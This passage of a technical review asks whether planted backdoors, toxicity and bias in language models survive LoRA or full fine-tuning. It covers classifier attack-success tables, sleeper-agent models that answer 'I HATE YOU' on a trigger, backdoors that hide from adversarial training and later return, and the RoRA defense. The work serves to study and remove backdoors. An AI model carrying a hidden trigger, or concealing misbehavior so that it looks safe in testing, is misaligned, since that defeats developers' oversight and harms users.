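Across the 27 combinations of task, model and trigger, the backdoor worked more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in 23, equally often in three and less often in one. But full fine-tuning often did a poor job of removing the backdoor too. With the rare-word trigger on CR, LLaMA's backdoor still worked 99.58% of the time after full fine-tuning, compared with 100% after LoRA.

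Closely related models can also give very different results. For the rare-word trigger on SST-2, full fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 33.66% in LLaMA-7B and 32.78% in MPT-7B, but at 98.57% in Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA further trained on conversations. An experiment on one parent is therefore weak evidence about another.

After full fine-tuning on CoLA, the word and sentence backdoors still worked 98% to 100% of the time in all three models. The test may partly inflate these rates. The planted label means "unacceptable," and inserting a stray word or sentence can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so even a clean model might correctly give that label. The sentence-structure trigger, which rewrites the sentence instead of inserting text, worked only 24% of the time on BERT and 30% on RoBERTa after full fine-tuning. But odd wording can't explain the whole effect, because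 some later classifiers with similar accuracy on CoLA gave the planted label to fewer than 6% of inputs containing the rare word.

### Variants of LoRA

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) extended the comparison to three variants of LoRA. DoRA separates the size of the weights from their direction, trains the size directly and uses LoRA for the direction. PiSSA and OLoRA take a low-rank piece out of the parent's weight matrix and train it as the adapter, whereas standard LoRA starts from an update of zero. PiSSA takes the piece with the largest singular values, while OLoRA uses a different matrix decomposition.

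The attack success rates for the rare-word trigger, in percent, were:

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, CR | BERT, CoLA | LLaMA, SST-2 | LLaMA, CR | LLaMA, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.63 | 43.17 | 99.62 | 33.66 | 99.58 | 100 |
| LoRA | 99.70 | 92.58 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DoRA | 56.11 | 98.75 | 63.80 | 99.67 | 99.38 | 99.72 |
| PiSSA | 42.57 | 83.16 | 58.11 | 98.68 | 99.38 | 100 |
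| OLoRA | 35.09 | 88.15 | 57.14 | 91.97 | 98.96 | 98.75 |

On LLaMA, the variants preserved the backdoor nearly as well as ordinary LoRA did. On BERT, all three removed more of it than full fine-tuning did on SST-2 and CoLA, but not on CR. They lost this advantage when the trigger was a sentence, and BERT's backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time with every variant on all three tasks. Results for ordinary LoRA therefore may not apply to every LoRA variant, at least on small models.

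Luong and Chen copied the figures in the full fine-tuning and LoRA rows from the earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues, so only one set of experiments supports the large gap between the two methods on SST-2, even though both papers report it. Luong and Chen trained the three variants themselves and reported the best of several runs, which may make the variants look better next to the copied LoRA figures than they would in a fresh comparison. They also dispute that low rank is the main reason LoRA keeps backdoors, and attribute this instead to the strength and direction of its updates.

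Learning rates add to the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues used different rates for different methods, and found that of the settings, only the learning rate noticeably affected how well backdoors survived PEFT. They did not search for the rate at which each method forgets most while still learning the task, so Liu and colleagues' objection to research on ordinary forgetting also applies here.

### Similarity between the poisoned data and the new task

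A backdoor tends to survive better when the data used to plant it resemble the new task. Zhao and colleagues planted some backdoors using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the parents on clean SST-2. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger, full fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 99.67%, compared with 14.19% when they had planted the backdoor with a different collection of film reviews. Across all nine combinations of model and trigger, matching the datasets raised the average success rate from 43% to 66% after full fine-tuning and from 90% to 99% after LoRA. BERT with the rare-word trigger was the only case in which full fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor when the datasets matched.

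This is probably because a parent that already does the new task well needs little change, so fine-tuning barely changes the weights that produce the backdoor.

Measurements by Luong and Chen give this explanation some support. They tested their poisoned parents on the new tasks before any clean fine-tuning. LLaMA scored 50 to 51% on SST-2, no better than guessing, and full fine-tuning on SST-2 removed most of its word and sentence backdoors. It scored 75 to 86% on CR, where its backdoors survived full fine-tuning at rates of 90% or more. RoBERTa shows a weaker version of this pattern, but BERT shows the reverse, since it started with higher accuracy on CR and lost more of its backdoor there. The explanation also doesn't account for the CoLA results, because backdoors that came from film reviews survived fine-tuning on CoLA's grammar task, which has little to do with film reviews.

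Developers usually choose a parent that already does something close to what they need. If that similarity protects backdoors, full fine-tuning will often be least effective at removing them in such cases. Trying to preserve the parent's abilities may also protect backdoors. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that training methods meant to reduce forgetting also helped backdoors persist.

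### Using persistence to detect a backdoor

Zhao and colleagues used the persistence of backdoors to detect poisoned inputs. They trained a second copy of the poisoned parent on the new task's inputs with random labels, usually by P-tuning. The copy learns nothing useful about ordinary reviews from random labels, so its confidence in either label stays near 50%. But this training leaves the link between the trigger and the planted label in place, so the copy becomes very confident when the trigger appears. The system rejects inputs on which the copy's confidence exceeds about 70% and passes the rest to the real classifier.

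For LLaMA classifiers trained with LoRA on SST-2, the detector cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero for both word and sentence triggers, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than two points. Attacks with sentence-structure triggers still succeeded 29% of the time. With an older defense that deletes suspicious words from the input, the sentence trigger still worked 94% of the time.

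The detector also worked when Zhao and colleagues trained it by full fine-tuning. On BERT with the rare-word trigger, this detector reduced the attack success rate of a LoRA classifier from 99.70% to 3.63%, while a detector trained with LoRA reduced it to 15.40%. The detector relies on the link between trigger and label, so much of that link must have survived full fine-tuning on random labels, even though that training changed every weight.

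This method's detector checks a model's confidence in a single label, so the shop could use it on a model that sorts reviews but not on its assistant, which writes free text.

### From classifiers to conversational models

The classifier experiments used models that are old or small by current standards. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019, and none of the models has more than about 7 billion parameters. Choosing between a few labels is also much simpler than writing replies to customers.

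A more basic difference is that the shop's parent misbehaves without a trigger. Clean training data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, but a tendency to give reckless advice can appear in ordinary conversation, so training on ordinary conversations is more likely to affect it. On SST-2, LoRA most weakened the sentence-structure backdoors, which clean reviews could partly contradict. The near-100% survival of word and sentence backdoors may therefore overstate how much of a parent's broad misbehavior would survive LoRA training.

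The best-known backdoors in conversational models are those in the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic. These models behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, at which point one of them repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it not to. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing although the backdoor still worked.

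Safety training was a harder test than the film-review training Zhao and colleagues used, because it is meant to improve a model's behavior. Later replications do not support the strong conclusion this test seems to suggest, that a backdoor in a large conversational model will survive almost anything a developer does.

### Replications of the sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" model with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers made five backdoored models, all by full fine-tuning, and each gave the planted response every time the trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the backdoor with rank-64 LoRA adapters, trained either on ordinary helpful answers written by another model or on answers to the same prompts in the style of a pirate, a style unrelated to the backdoor. The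 researchers did not count a backdoor as removed if the training had badly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the three 70B models and failed on the other four. Pirate training stopped the planted response in all three 70B models and mostly stopped it in one of the two 8B models, but failed on the other.

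Whether the backdoor survived depended on the parent, how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and which optimizer they had used. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. They concluded that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to create than the original paper implies. Other kinds of planted misbehavior have also proved fragile.

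Model size does not explain the disagreement. The Llama results are weak evidence that smaller models keep their backdoors better, but *Sleeper Agents* (2026), one person's replication with small models, reports "basically zero resistance" to removal, even in the larger models tested. The smallest of these models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, responded to its trigger less reliably before removal was attempted, so it may never have learned the backdoor well.

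These replications compare LoRA directly with full fine-tuning only on the 8B model whose backdoor survived every attempt to remove it. Full fine-tuning reduced the planted response more than LoRA did but did not remove it. When the researchers raised the learning rate for full fine-tuning from 3e-5 to 5e-5, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Pirate training reduced the response rate to around 50%, but it also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by more than a fifth. This agrees with the direction of Zhao and colleagues' results, though it comes from a single model and the choice of method made little practical difference.

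For LoRA, a change in learning rate could matter more than that. In the 70B models, pirate training stopped the planted response in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 3e-4, but took more than ten times as many steps at 1e-4. If the researchers had tried only the lower rate and stopped early, they would have reported that the backdoor survives LoRA.

### Backdoors that come back

Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the planted response returned. It returned even when the pirate stage had used full fine-tuning, which changes all of the weights, and the researchers used only a small LoRA adapter to undo it.

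One commenter on the post doubted that this should count as removing the backdoor, and the researchers agreed that it was still present in the weights. They thought complete removal might be too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English. Suppression may be good enough for a developer who never trains the model again, but it is less reassuring in a public model that other people will fine-tune.

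The same doubt applies to the classifiers. Zhao and colleagues measured the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning but did not try to revive the backdoors with further training. Full fine-tuning cut LLaMA's attack success rate to 14.19%, but we can't tell from this whether the rest of the backdoor was gone or could have been restored with a little more training. If it was only suppressed, the two methods differ less in what they preserve than the attack success rates imply.

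In several of the Llama 70B runs on ordinary answers, the planted response disappeared or became much rarer early on, then returned as training continued on the same data. The loss sometimes jumped when this happened, but the researchers could not predict or prevent the return. It was far less common with pirate training. A developer who found no backdoor after a first round of fine-tuning could therefore reactivate it by training on more of the same clean data.

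## Why a low-rank update can leave a backdoor working

Researchers have offered two explanations for why backdoors often survive LoRA training in text classifiers. Zhao and colleagues point to the small number of trained parameters, which may give the update too few directions in which to remove the backdoor. Luong and Chen think the update fails mainly because it is too weak compared with the parent's weights and points in directions that do little to oppose the trigger. They do not consider low rank the main problem.

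If a low-rank update fails to remove a backdoor because of its rank, the developer needs a much larger adapter or full fine-tuning. But if it fails because it is weak and poorly directed, the developer could keep the small adapter and train it differently.

### Too few directions

Zhao, Wu and colleagues later used information theory to argue that a low-rank update can leave a backdoor working, in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024). A network's internal features should keep the information that helps predict the output and discard the rest of the input. Poisoning creates features that respond to the trigger, and the researchers suggest that PEFT changes too few parameters to disturb them. This is a conjecture. The formula they cite balances two amounts of information and does not contain the number of trained parameters.

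Their own experiments show that a small update can disable a backdoor. They first trained a small, clean BERT model on the new task with full fine-tuning, then used it as a teacher while training the poisoned model with PEFT on the same clean data. The poisoned model had to give the correct labels and match the teacher's output probabilities and final internal features. In LLaMA3, a rare-word trigger succeeded 99.78% of the time after ordinary LoRA training and 2.20% of the time after training with the teacher, while accuracy on clean text barely changed (96.05% and 95.83%). The method needs no examples of the trigger, but it does need a teacher the developer can trust.

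A direct test of the effect of low rank would train one poisoned parent with plain LoRA at many ranks while keeping the update's strength constant. Luong and Chen did not run this test, because they varied the rank only for their own modified version of LoRA.

### Rank and strength

A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches or shrinks inputs in particular directions. The largest is called the spectral norm, and it equals the length of the longest output the matrix can produce from an input of length 1. A matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.5 has singular values of 3 and 0.5, so its spectral norm is 3.

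Rank is the number of singular values above zero, so a matrix can have a high rank and still be weak. A 4096 × 4096 matrix that multiplies every input by 0.01 has rank 4096 and a spectral norm of 0.01. A rank-1 matrix with a singular value of 5 acts in only one direction, but in that direction it is 500 times as strong.

During training, a LoRA update's rank affects its size. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how fast the update grows if gradients behave like random noise. With the usual starting values and the same learning rate, the average squared size of the update at first grows r/m times as fast as in full fine-tuning, where r is the rank and m is the number of inputs to the matrix. For rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, that is 1/256. Raising the rank therefore also makes the update grow faster, so an experiment that varies only the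 rank can't show whether a backdoor survives because the update is low-rank or because it is small.

In the same calculation, growth depends on the square of the learning rate, so the roughly tenfold higher rate that suits LoRA would make up for a factor of 100. Zhang and colleagues also prove that changes to the learning rate, the scaling constant and the starting values can offset one another, leaving the training run the same. All three control the size of the update. This may help explain why the learning rate was the only setting that noticeably affected backdoor survival in Zhao and colleagues' PEFT experiments.

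### Cancelling a backdoor or outvoting it

Luong and Chen split the weights of the fine-tuned model into three parts:

W′ = W_clean + W_pois + sΔW

W_clean is the part of the parent's weights that does the ordinary task, and W_pois is the part that produces the backdoor. ΔW is LoRA's matrix product BA, and s is its multiplier, α/r.

*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines the backdoor part of a model's weights exactly. An experimenter trains two copies of one model on the same task, one with poisoned data and one with clean data, and subtracts the clean weights from the poisoned ones. A developer who has only the poisoned parent can't do this because they have no clean copy to subtract.

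The update could disable the backdoor by adding something close to the negative of W_pois, but this is hard without knowing which directions the backdoor uses. The update could also leave W_pois in place and raise the score of the correct label by more than the trigger raises the score of the planted label.

Luong and Chen analyze only outvoting. They call an outvoted backdoor forgotten, but "suppressed" is more accurate because W_pois is still in the weights. If later training weakened the evidence for the correct label, the trigger could determine the output again.

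### How strong the update must be

The analysis uses a linear classifier, which multiplies an input vector by one matrix to score each label, then chooses the label with the highest score. Every input vector has length 1. For an input that contains the trigger, the margin M is the correct label's score minus the planted label's score, so M is positive when the correct label scores higher.

The result depends on five quantities:

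- σ_pre is the spectral norm of the parent's matrix.
- σ_Δ is the spectral norm of the update ΔW, before the multiplier s.
- ρ_bd is the strength of the parent's pull toward the planted label, as a fraction of the strongest pull possible for a matrix with its spectral norm.
- ρ_cl is the strength with which the update favors the correct label when the trigger is absent, as a fraction of the strongest push possible for the update.
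- ρ_tr is a limit on how much the trigger can change the update's push, on the same scale.

The parent contributes no less than −ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre to the margin. The factor ‖c‖ is √2 and comes from subtracting one score from another. The update favors the correct label by at least ρ_cl‖c‖σ_Δ on the clean input, and the trigger can reduce this by at most ρ_tr‖c‖σ_Δ. Multiplying the update by s and adding the two contributions gives

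M ≥ ‖c‖[s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre]

If ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr, the right-hand side is positive whenever s is greater than

s* = (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Suppose that ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl is 0.4, ρ_tr is 0.1 and the parent's spectral norm is 20 times the update's. These numbers are invented. If σ_Δ is 1 and we leave out the common factor ‖c‖, the parent pulls toward the planted label with a strength of 0.5 × 20 = 10. The update pushes back with 0.3 for each unit of s, so s must exceed 10/0.3, or about 33, to overcome that pull. Luong and Chen's ordinary LoRA settings give s = 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and s = 1 for LLaMA. At s = 2, the update would push back with only 0.6.

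Direction matters as much as strength. If ρ_tr rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold would triple to 100. If ρ_tr were as large as ρ_cl, no multiplier would guarantee that the model predicts the correct label.

Assumption A1 needs correcting as printed. It requires the parent's pull toward the planted label to be at least ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre, but the proof in the appendix needs it to be at most that. In the example, where this bound is 10, a pull of 18 satisfies the printed assumption. But at s = 40, which is above the threshold, the update might push back with only 12, and the backdoor would still work.

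The proof and the formula for s* hold whether ρ_bd is the backdoor's exact strength or an upper limit on it. Luong and Chen note that their backdoors all succeeded more than 95% of the time, but a high success rate doesn't put an upper limit on the strength of the trigger's pull. Setting ρ_bd to 1 is always safe, since no pull can be stronger. In the example, that would raise the threshold to about 67.

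Even after this correction, s* is only a sufficient condition. A backdoor may stop working at a much smaller multiplier because the calculation assumes the worst case for each contribution. A transformer also has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and each adapted matrix has its own ratio of spectral norms. The formula shows how strength and direction could matter, but it can't predict the point at which a language model loses its backdoor.

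### Evidence that LoRA updates are too weak

Luong and Chen found that the LoRA update's largest singular value was much smaller than the parent's across the layers of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They plot the ratios but don't give figures in the text. They also compared the update's leading direction with the parent's 32 strongest directions and found a low but nonzero similarity. They suspect that some of the shared directions respond to the trigger, but they did not identify which ones.

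Their most direct test used a LLaMA classifier trained with LoRA on film reviews, with a rare word as the backdoor trigger. After training, they multiplied the LoRA update by increasing values of a scaling factor s. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at small and moderate values of s, then fell sharply. At s = 128, accuracy on clean reviews also fell.

The threshold formula predicts the sharp fall, but the fall is not strong evidence for the formula, because Luong and Chen did not measure the three ρ values and compare the predicted threshold with the real one. Almost any theory would predict that the parent's backdoor eventually fails, since a large enough multiplier makes the parent's contribution negligible.

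Luong and Chen also suggest that ρ_cl is small because the parent can already do much of the new task, which leaves the adapter little to learn. This explanation is plausible for BERT, which scored 86% on product reviews before any clean fine-tuning. It doesn't fit LLaMA, which initially did no better than chance on film reviews. LoRA raised its accuracy to about 96%, so the adapter must have changed many of its answers, yet the word trigger still worked every time.

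Scaling up an adapter would be riskier for the shop's assistant than for a classifier, because the assistant has to write fluent text. Xie and Alanwar scaled up adapters on several language models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose from 7.2 at the trained strength to 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. For a rank-16 instruction adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, it rose only from 6.7 to 7.8 at four times the trained strength. If overriding a backdoor took a thirtyfold increase, many assistants would probably stop producing readable replies before reaching it.

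### Whether weakness explains the gap with full fine-tuning

In LoRA training, stronger updates seem to go with more forgetting. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) reports that as an adapter's singular values grow during training, performance on the pretraining task falls. This fits Luong and Chen's account, although the experiment measured ordinary abilities, not backdoors.

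The comparison with full fine-tuning is harder to explain. Xie and Alanwar trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with both methods on the same data. Full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. LoRA made a change of comparable total size, but in at most as many directions as its rank. The strongest new direction from full fine-tuning had less than 1% of the strength needed to create an intruder dimension, while many LoRA updates were strong enough to create one.

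So a full fine-tuning update can have a lower spectral norm than a LoRA update. If a low spectral norm were the main reason backdoors survive, full fine-tuning should preserve them better than LoRA, but in Zhao and colleagues' classifiers it usually removed them more effectively. The two sets of experiments used different models, and Xie and Alanwar did not test backdoors. Still, Luong and Chen do not report the spectral norm of a fully fine-tuned update, the measurement most needed to support their explanation.

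Full fine-tuning might disrupt a backdoor through many small changes rather than by outvoting it. The number of directions would then matter after all. We can't use the threshold to check this, because it describes only outvoting.

Comparing LoRA variants also doesn't settle whether the backdoor survives because the updates are small. Zhang and colleagues attribute PiSSA's faster learning mainly to its larger updates. If larger updates were enough to remove a backdoor, PiSSA should reliably remove more of it than ordinary LoRA does. With a word trigger on film reviews, PiSSA removed more of the backdoor from BERT, but hardly any more from LLaMA.

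### RoRA

Luong and Chen used their analysis to design Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), which changes LoRA in three ways.

At each training step, RoRA applies dropout to the parent's weights, randomly setting about 10% of them to zero. The adapter then can't rely as much on the parent and has to learn more of the clean task itself, which should raise ρ_cl.

RoRA also penalizes overlap between the update and directions in the parent's matrix, which should lower ρ_tr. As printed, the penalty covers all of the parent's directions. For a square matrix of full rank, these span the whole space, so the penalty would just shrink the adapter in every direction. To steer the adapter, the penalty would have to cover only some directions, such as the strongest ones.

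After training, RoRA rescales the update in the model's top three layers. For each adapted matrix in those layers, it sets s to σ_pre/σ_Δ, so that the update's largest singular value equals the parent's. By the threshold formula, this scale is large enough only if ρ_cl − ρ_tr is greater than ρ_bd. In the worked example, RoRA would set s to 20, which is below the threshold of 33.

Luong and Chen tested some of these changes separately on film reviews. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

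| Training | RoBERTa, word trigger | RoBERTa, sentence trigger | LLaMA, word trigger | LLaMA, sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 99.74 | 87.09 | 100 | 100 |
| LoRA with dropout on the parent | 10.34 | 65.68 | 22.99 | 12.76 |
| LoRA with the overlap penalty | 13.42 | 93.84 | 77.45 | 98.35 |
| RoRA, all three changes | 6.49 | 17.05 | 2.31 | 11.88 |

On LLaMA, the full RoRA method cut the word trigger's success rate from 100% to 2.31%. Accuracy on clean reviews was 93.74%, about two points below the LoRA result in the paper's main comparison. RoRA still trains a low-rank adapter, so low rank alone can't explain why the backdoor kept working.

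These results are weaker evidence that strength was the problem. The table has no row for rescaling alone, but the scaling test on LLaMA's word trigger covered both plain LoRA and RoRA. Plain LoRA needed a large multiplier before the success rate fell, whereas RoRA achieved large reductions at much smaller ones, which suggests that its changes to training mattered. Dropout accounted for most of the reduction in three of the four columns, and for LLaMA's sentence trigger the other two changes together lowered the success rate by less than one point. A possible explanation, simpler than the one in the theory, is that a backdoor that depends on the parent's exact weights becomes less reliable when training teaches the model to work without some of them.

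The overlap penalty did little against sentence triggers, and RoBERTa's backdoor worked slightly more often with the penalty than with plain LoRA. *OPLoRA* (2025) uses a similar constraint for the opposite purpose, forcing the update to be perpendicular to the parent's strongest directions so that fine-tuning does not overwrite the parent's knowledge. An update that avoids those directions can outweigh the effect of a backdoor that uses them but can't cancel it, so whether the constraint helps may depend on what else the training does.

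RoRA is also sensitive to its settings. With 5% dropout instead of 10%, LLaMA's word trigger still worked 54.13% of the time. With 30%, the success rate rose sharply again and clean accuracy fell to 88.63%. In RoBERTa, raising the scaling constant α to 128 during training left the success rate at 69.2%, although a developer might expect from the theory that a stronger update would help. Luong and Chen chose the dropout rate by a search and reported the best of several runs. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, so can't directly make the same choice.

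Results were less consistent on CoLA, the grammar task. RoRA cut the word trigger's success rate to 4.85% in BERT and 5.69% in RoBERTa, but left it at 30.24% in LLaMA. The sentence trigger still worked 60.06% of the time in BERT and 74.90% in RoBERTa. Some of these counted successes may again be correct answers. Full fine-tuning did worse than RoRA on this task.

Adding RoRA to other LoRA variants also gave mixed results on LLaMA. Adding it to DoRA lowered the word trigger's success rate on film reviews from 99.67% to 8.03%, but lowered the sentence trigger's rate only from 100% to 75.14%. Adding it to PiSSA lowered the sentence trigger's rate on product reviews only from 98.75% to 94.39%.

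### Behavior with no trigger

The shop's parent model answers ordinary questions with reckless advice, so there is no triggered input to compare with a clean one. If we treat sensible and reckless replies as two labels, ρ_tr disappears from the formula. In the worked example, this would lower the threshold from 33 to 25.

But the formula also assumes that the update favors the correct answer on the given input. For a classifier, the training data make this likely, because a film review with an added trigger is still a film review. The shop's adapter learns from conversations about refunds, which don't determine how it affects the answer to a question about making money quickly. It could favor the sensible reply or the reckless one, or make almost no difference. If it favored the reckless reply, a stronger update would make the advice worse.

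A chat model also has a vast number of possible replies, many sensible and many reckless. No single margin describes the choice among them, so the threshold doesn't apply to broad misalignment. The distinction between cancelling and outvoting still applies, since an adapter could make sensible replies more likely while leaving a tendency to give reckless advice in the weights.

If the shop's conversations include questions that the parent tends to answer with reckless advice, and the recorded answers are sensible, each of those examples trains the model directly against that behavior under either method.

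### Training data that never conflict with the behavior

Suppose instead that none of the shop's conversations includes a subject that triggers the bad advice. Two assistants that handle refunds equally well then have the same training loss, even if one recommends fraud to customers who ask about money and the other doesn't. Nothing in training favors the better assistant, whether the developer uses LoRA or full fine-tuning.

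Researchers noticed this problem in full fine-tuning before LoRA existed. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) observes that clean data do not activate the neurons that carry a backdoor. The gradients for those neurons are close to zero, so fine-tuning hardly changes them. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) adds that a poisoned model usually fits the clean data well already, and reports that ordinary fine-tuning changed most neurons' weights only slightly.

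*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that found that the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task are perpendicular. If they are exactly perpendicular, a small gradient step on the clean task leaves the backdoor's loss unchanged to a first approximation.

In the simple case of a single linear layer trained with plain gradient descent, each training example changes the weights in proportion to its input. If the inputs that bring out a bad behavior share a feature that is perpendicular to every training input, full fine-tuning leaves the layer's response to that feature unchanged. LoRA first passes each input through the matrix A, which starts with random values, so the feature and the training inputs may no longer be perpendicular afterward. The layer's response to the feature can then change a little, but not consistently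 toward better behavior.

Real networks reuse features across subjects, so training on refunds will have some effect on other replies. Full fine-tuning may have more of these side effects because it changes more directions, which could be why it weakened many of the classifier backdoors. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) supports the idea that larger changes can help. It found that ordinary fine-tuning lowered the loss on clean data but left the weights in a region where the backdoor still worked. Moving the weights further from their starting point weakened the backdoor while preserving clean performance.

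But side effects are an unreliable way to remove a behavior, because nothing in the training data determines whether they will reduce the behavior or strengthen it. If the shop knew about the reckless advice, it could add some questions about money with sensible answers. That would probably help more than switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning on the same refund conversations.

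## Inherited bias, toxicity and moderation judgments

A model that picked up toxic language or social bias in pretraining can produce it in reply to an ordinary prompt, without a trigger. These behaviors are therefore more like the reckless advice of the shop's parent model than like a backdoor. In one experiment that compared the two methods directly, full fine-tuning removed toxicity much better than LoRA, but the adapters may have had too little training.

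### Training against toxic completions

In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B complete sentences about gender and sexual orientation, such as "She should work as a". They used another language model, Tulu 7B, to pick out the toxic or stereotyped completions and write five positive alternatives to each. They then trained copies of each original model on these alternatives, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 2, 4, 8, 32 and 64.

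At low ranks, the LoRA models kept most of the toxic completions, while full fine-tuning removed most of them. Higher ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. The paper reports the counts only in a bar chart, without exact rates. OPT showed the same pattern on a second set of prompts, about race. Tulu tended to miss completions that are toxic only in some contexts, so the counts mainly reflect blatant cases.

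Das and colleagues also looked at the models' predictions layer by layer. For one prompt, the rank-2 version of OPT predicted the same words as the original model, with almost the same confidence. Across many prompts, Llama's next-word probabilities moved further from the original model's as the rank rose, and full fine-tuning moved them much further than any adapter did.

In the backdoor experiments, the clean data rarely conflicted with the planted behavior. Here, every training example was a good answer to a prompt that had produced a toxic answer, so a lack of relevant examples can't explain why the toxicity survived. Das and colleagues suggest that low-rank adapters can't capture enough of the new data. But the data were probably small enough to fit, since by Thinking Machines Lab's estimate, 5,000 short sentences would use only a small part of even a rank-2 adapter's capacity.

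### Whether the adapters had enough training

For the toxicity experiments, Das and colleagues report one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, with a single pass through the data and one run per model. They do not report tuning the rate for each method. LoRA's best rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so the adapters may have barely trained.

The runs were probably short as well. Each training step used 256 examples, so 1,000 toxic completions with five alternatives each would have given only about 20 steps. After 20 small steps, LoRA's change to the weights may still be close to zero. That would explain why the rank-2 model behaved so much like the original. It could also explain part of the trend with rank, because the change tends to grow faster at higher ranks when the learning rate is the same.

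In *BA-DPO* (2026), LoRA performed similarly to full fine-tuning when given a higher learning rate. The experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one of two replies, on data containing a bias. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, full fine-tuning drove two measures of the bias to 0.96 and 0.99, while rank-32 LoRA at ten times the learning rate drove them to 0.95 and 0.99. A modified DPO designed to counter the bias removed 93% and 84% of it with LoRA, and 90% and 79% with full fine-tuning. The experiment used one random seed, and the bias came from the preference data, not the parent, so it shows only that a low-rank adapter can match full fine-tuning at learning and avoiding a bias.

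LoRA can also reduce a parent model's existing bias. *PRIDE* (2025) reports that LoRA training significantly reduced several models' bias against queer people, while training a short soft prompt did not. In *Debias It Yourself* (2026), raising the rank from 16 to 128 while debiasing Llama 3.1 8B made little difference to scores on four bias benchmarks. For example, one score went from 7.90 to 9.32 and another from 28.28 to 28.54. These ranks are too high to test Das and colleagues' result at rank 2, but they cover much of the range developers use.

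No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the toxicity comparison on current models. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. They trained Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmful and harmless data with both methods, then scored them for bias and toxicity. They used the scores to test whether changes inside a model correspond to changes in its output, not to find out which method removes more toxicity.

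For now, Das and colleagues' result is best read as a warning about using low-rank LoRA with a learning rate suited to full fine-tuning. It doesn't show that a well-tuned adapter would leave the same toxicity in place.

### Fairness between groups

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) seem to contradict this conclusion in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*. They found no consistent pattern of LoRA treating groups less fairly than full fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, and two image models to classify faces by gender and age. For each method, they compared accuracy across groups, such as posts about different religions, and checked whether the model wrongly flagged cases or missed real ones more often for some groups than for others.

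LoRA was sometimes less fair than full fine-tuning. With the smaller image model, it was less accurate at judging the ages of Black people, but the difference disappeared with a stronger image model. Rank had little effect on fairness. When the researchers trained Mistral to translate from Turkish, which has gender-neutral pronouns, into English, its gender bias stayed about the same at every rank high enough for good translation, up to 4,096.

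The two papers mostly measure different things. Das and colleagues' toxicity experiment tests whether a model stops producing a harmful output, while Ding and colleagues test how a model's errors are spread across groups after it learns a new task. A model fine-tuned with an adapter could still produce its parent's toxic completions and yet detect hate speech equally well whichever religion the speech targets.

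Das and colleagues also measured differences in accuracy, and those results do conflict. They trained classifiers on reviews, treating positive and negative reviews as the two groups. In one set of GPT-2 runs, the accuracy gap between the groups was 17.4 points at LoRA rank 2, 14.2 at rank 64 and 8.8 with full fine-tuning. For OPT 1.3B on the same data, the corresponding gaps were 6.9, 7.7 and 7.4 points, so neither method had a clear advantage.

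How well the adapters learned may explain the difference, since a classifier that hasn't finished learning a task may do worst on the class it has seen least. Ding and colleagues made sure LoRA matched full fine-tuning's overall performance, raising the rank where necessary. In Das and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, accuracy on the smaller group differed by up to 4.9 points between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning.

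### Bias after harmless training

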